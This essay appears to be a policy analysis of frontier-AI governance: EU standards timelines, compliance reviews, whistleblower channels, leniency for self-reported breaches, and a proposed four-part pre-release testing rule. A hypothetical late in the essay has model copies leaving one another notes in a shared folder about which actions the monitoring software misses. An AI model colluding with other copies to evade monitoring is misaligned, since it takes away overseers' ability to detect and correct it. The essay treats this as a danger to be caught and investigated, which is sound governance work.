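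A Commission proposal would cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It would also clarify when the Commission can issue its own specifications as a back-up. Even at the new average, a standard requested at the end of 2026 would arrive at the end of 2030, and developers will have replaced today's models many times by then.

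If the standards arrive, they could spread a mistake widely, as New Zealand's guaranteed building methods did. Schuett and colleagues warn against delegating details to a body that industry dominates and outsiders can't observe. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request on 27 November for a more open process. A presumption that expires after a year or two unless the regulator renews it would limit the damage from a bad standard.

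### Outside reviews of compliance

An outside reviewer can check whether a company has kept to its framework, as Illinois will require from 2028. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risk if the company followed it. A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance review every year.

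The reviewer first has to turn promises into things to check. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues break this promise into yes-or-no controls, such as whether two named people monitor the safety case and whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter. These are easy to check, but the two monitors could still miss problems, so a reviewer should also ask what they have found.

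Some promises may be too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment that needs a clearer definition. If a reviewer had questioned "in conjunction with" in 2025, OpenAI could have decided what the phrase meant before it had a model to launch. An annual review could easily come too late, so a company would also need a review when a model approaches a threshold.

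Reviews are expensive and expose secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone from Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data held by Capital One. Reviewers can also make mistakes, or hesitate to fail a large client for fear of losing it. Homewood and colleagues like the idea of pairing the big accounting firms, which know how to conduct reviews but know little about frontier AI, with evaluation groups such as METR, which understand frontier AI but know less about conducting reviews. METR is among the authors' own institutions, but the suggestion still makes sense.

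A reviewer also depends on what staff are willing to say. Staff sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior management, but they may also hold back. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons, including fear of retaliation, a belief that nothing will change, confidentiality agreements and the money staff stand to make from a successful release. They cite an experiment in which groups with a shared reward behaved dishonestly together. If reviewers read internal messages, staff may move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

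Their remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. These seem sensible, but the compliance bonuses they suggest could backfire, because an evaluator who loses money when the reviewer finds a breach has a new reason to hide one. A bonus for reporting breaches would avoid this, although some people might then report trivial ones.

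### Concerns without proof and prompt self-reports

A company can make it easier to raise a concern by requiring only that the concern be honest. The employee would not have to name a clause, prove a danger or know whether anyone had broken a rule. OpenAI's policy on safety concerns already comes close to this, but it does not commit the company to assessing the substance of a concern. Some staff keep quiet because they expect nothing to change, so giving employees a right to an answer is probably as important as letting them speak.

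Programmes that reward outsiders for finding software flaws offer an example to follow. Schuett and colleagues list best practices for these programmes, including a safe harbour for the finder and permission to publish the flaw after a set number of days. The deadline gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Publishing a way to misuse an AI model could be dangerous, so an internal version of such a programme might send a concern to the board if it is still unanswered at the deadline.

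Such a route takes reviewers' time. At a hypothetical company that receives 200 concerns a year, spending three hours on each would take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year, which a frontier developer can staff. A more likely problem than lack of time is that reviewers answer every concern politely and change nothing. Publishing the number of concerns that led to a change would make this easier to notice.

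Protection for prompt self-reporting applies to breaches that a company or employee has already committed. Danish air traffic controllers get immunity if they report within 72 hours, but a regulator can offer companies a smaller fine instead. Suppose the fine is $1 million and the regulator discovers 30% of hidden breaches. Hiding a breach then costs the company $300,000 on average, so a company that cares only about fines will report only if the reduced fine is lower than that. If the regulator triples the fine for hidden breaches, hiding one costs $900,000 on average, and the regulator can charge $800,000 for a reported breach while still making it cheaper to report.

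A regulator that punishes concealment harshly can therefore stay fairly strict with companies that confess. But it cannot waive private lawsuits, so a company that fears those more than fines may still keep quiet. Anthropic admitted its three-day delay without any promise of leniency, but that breach was harmless. A reduced fine would do more to encourage companies to admit breaches that are embarrassing or expensive.

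### One requirement in four parts

The requirement to test models before release could combine most of these devices.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| General duty | Test each model well enough to judge whether it could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. Completing the specific minimum does not by itself meet this duty. |
| Specific minimum | Before testing, confirm that the test environment cannot reach outside systems. At least 14 days before release, finish at least one test each for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Record the model version, date, score and effort the testers made. |
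| Trigger for escalation | If a score exceeds the limit set before the test, or anyone reports credible signs of a severe danger that no test covers, pause the release and any activity in which the danger appeared. A reviewer with no stake in the launch decides in writing whether to resume. If it is unclear whether this condition is met, treat it as met. |
| Protected route | Anyone who works on the model, including a contractor, may raise a concern without showing a breach. The reviewer answers in writing within five days, or the concern goes to the board. Nobody may punish an honest report, or an honest mistake that the person reports within 72 hours. |

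Under this wording, the engineer in the original example could prove both that the cyberattack test was missing and that test T was late. The check on the test environment and the power to pause a test as well as a release are included because the break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were still testing.

Now suppose the team has done everything the minimum requires and every score is below its limit. On 24 June, six days before release, the engineer notices a behavior nobody planned for: copies of the model running together in the cyberattack test have been leaving one another notes in a shared folder about which actions the monitoring software misses.

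Under the exact wording, the team has done everything required. Under the list-based wording, it has a test and a justification for each listed danger. Under the broad wording, a manager can reply that the testing was adequate. The engineer could object under any of them, but nothing would require anyone to delay the launch.

Under the combined wording, the engineer reports the notes that day, and the reviewer has until 29 June to answer. The manager argues that the copies were only sharing useful information, as customers will want them to. Because the point is unclear, the release and the test both pause. The reviewer asks the team to run the copies with and without the shared folder and compare how much the monitoring misses. The launch moves to July. If the reviewer had let the launch go ahead on 30 June, the company would have a signed explanation, written before anyone knew the outcome.

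Staff can still disagree about which signs are "credible", which dangers are "severe" and how thorough the new test must be. A reviewer who owns shares in the company has a financial interest in every launch, even without a bonus tied to this one. The instruction to pause when in doubt also causes delays. If ten such concerns a year each delay a launch by five days and nine prove harmless, the company loses 45 days of launch time to false alarms, and managers will press the reviewer to read "credible" narrowly. Allowing the reviewer to dismiss a weak concern within hours, with written reasons, would reduce the delays but also make a hasty dismissal easier.

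Everything after 24 June also depends on the engineer having opened the folder. The general duty applies even to a danger that nobody notices, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will look where the danger is.

A company might also hesitate to publish such a requirement, because SB 53 gives an advantage to rivals that promise less. A statute could remove that advantage by requiring every large developer to adopt the specific minimum and the protected route.
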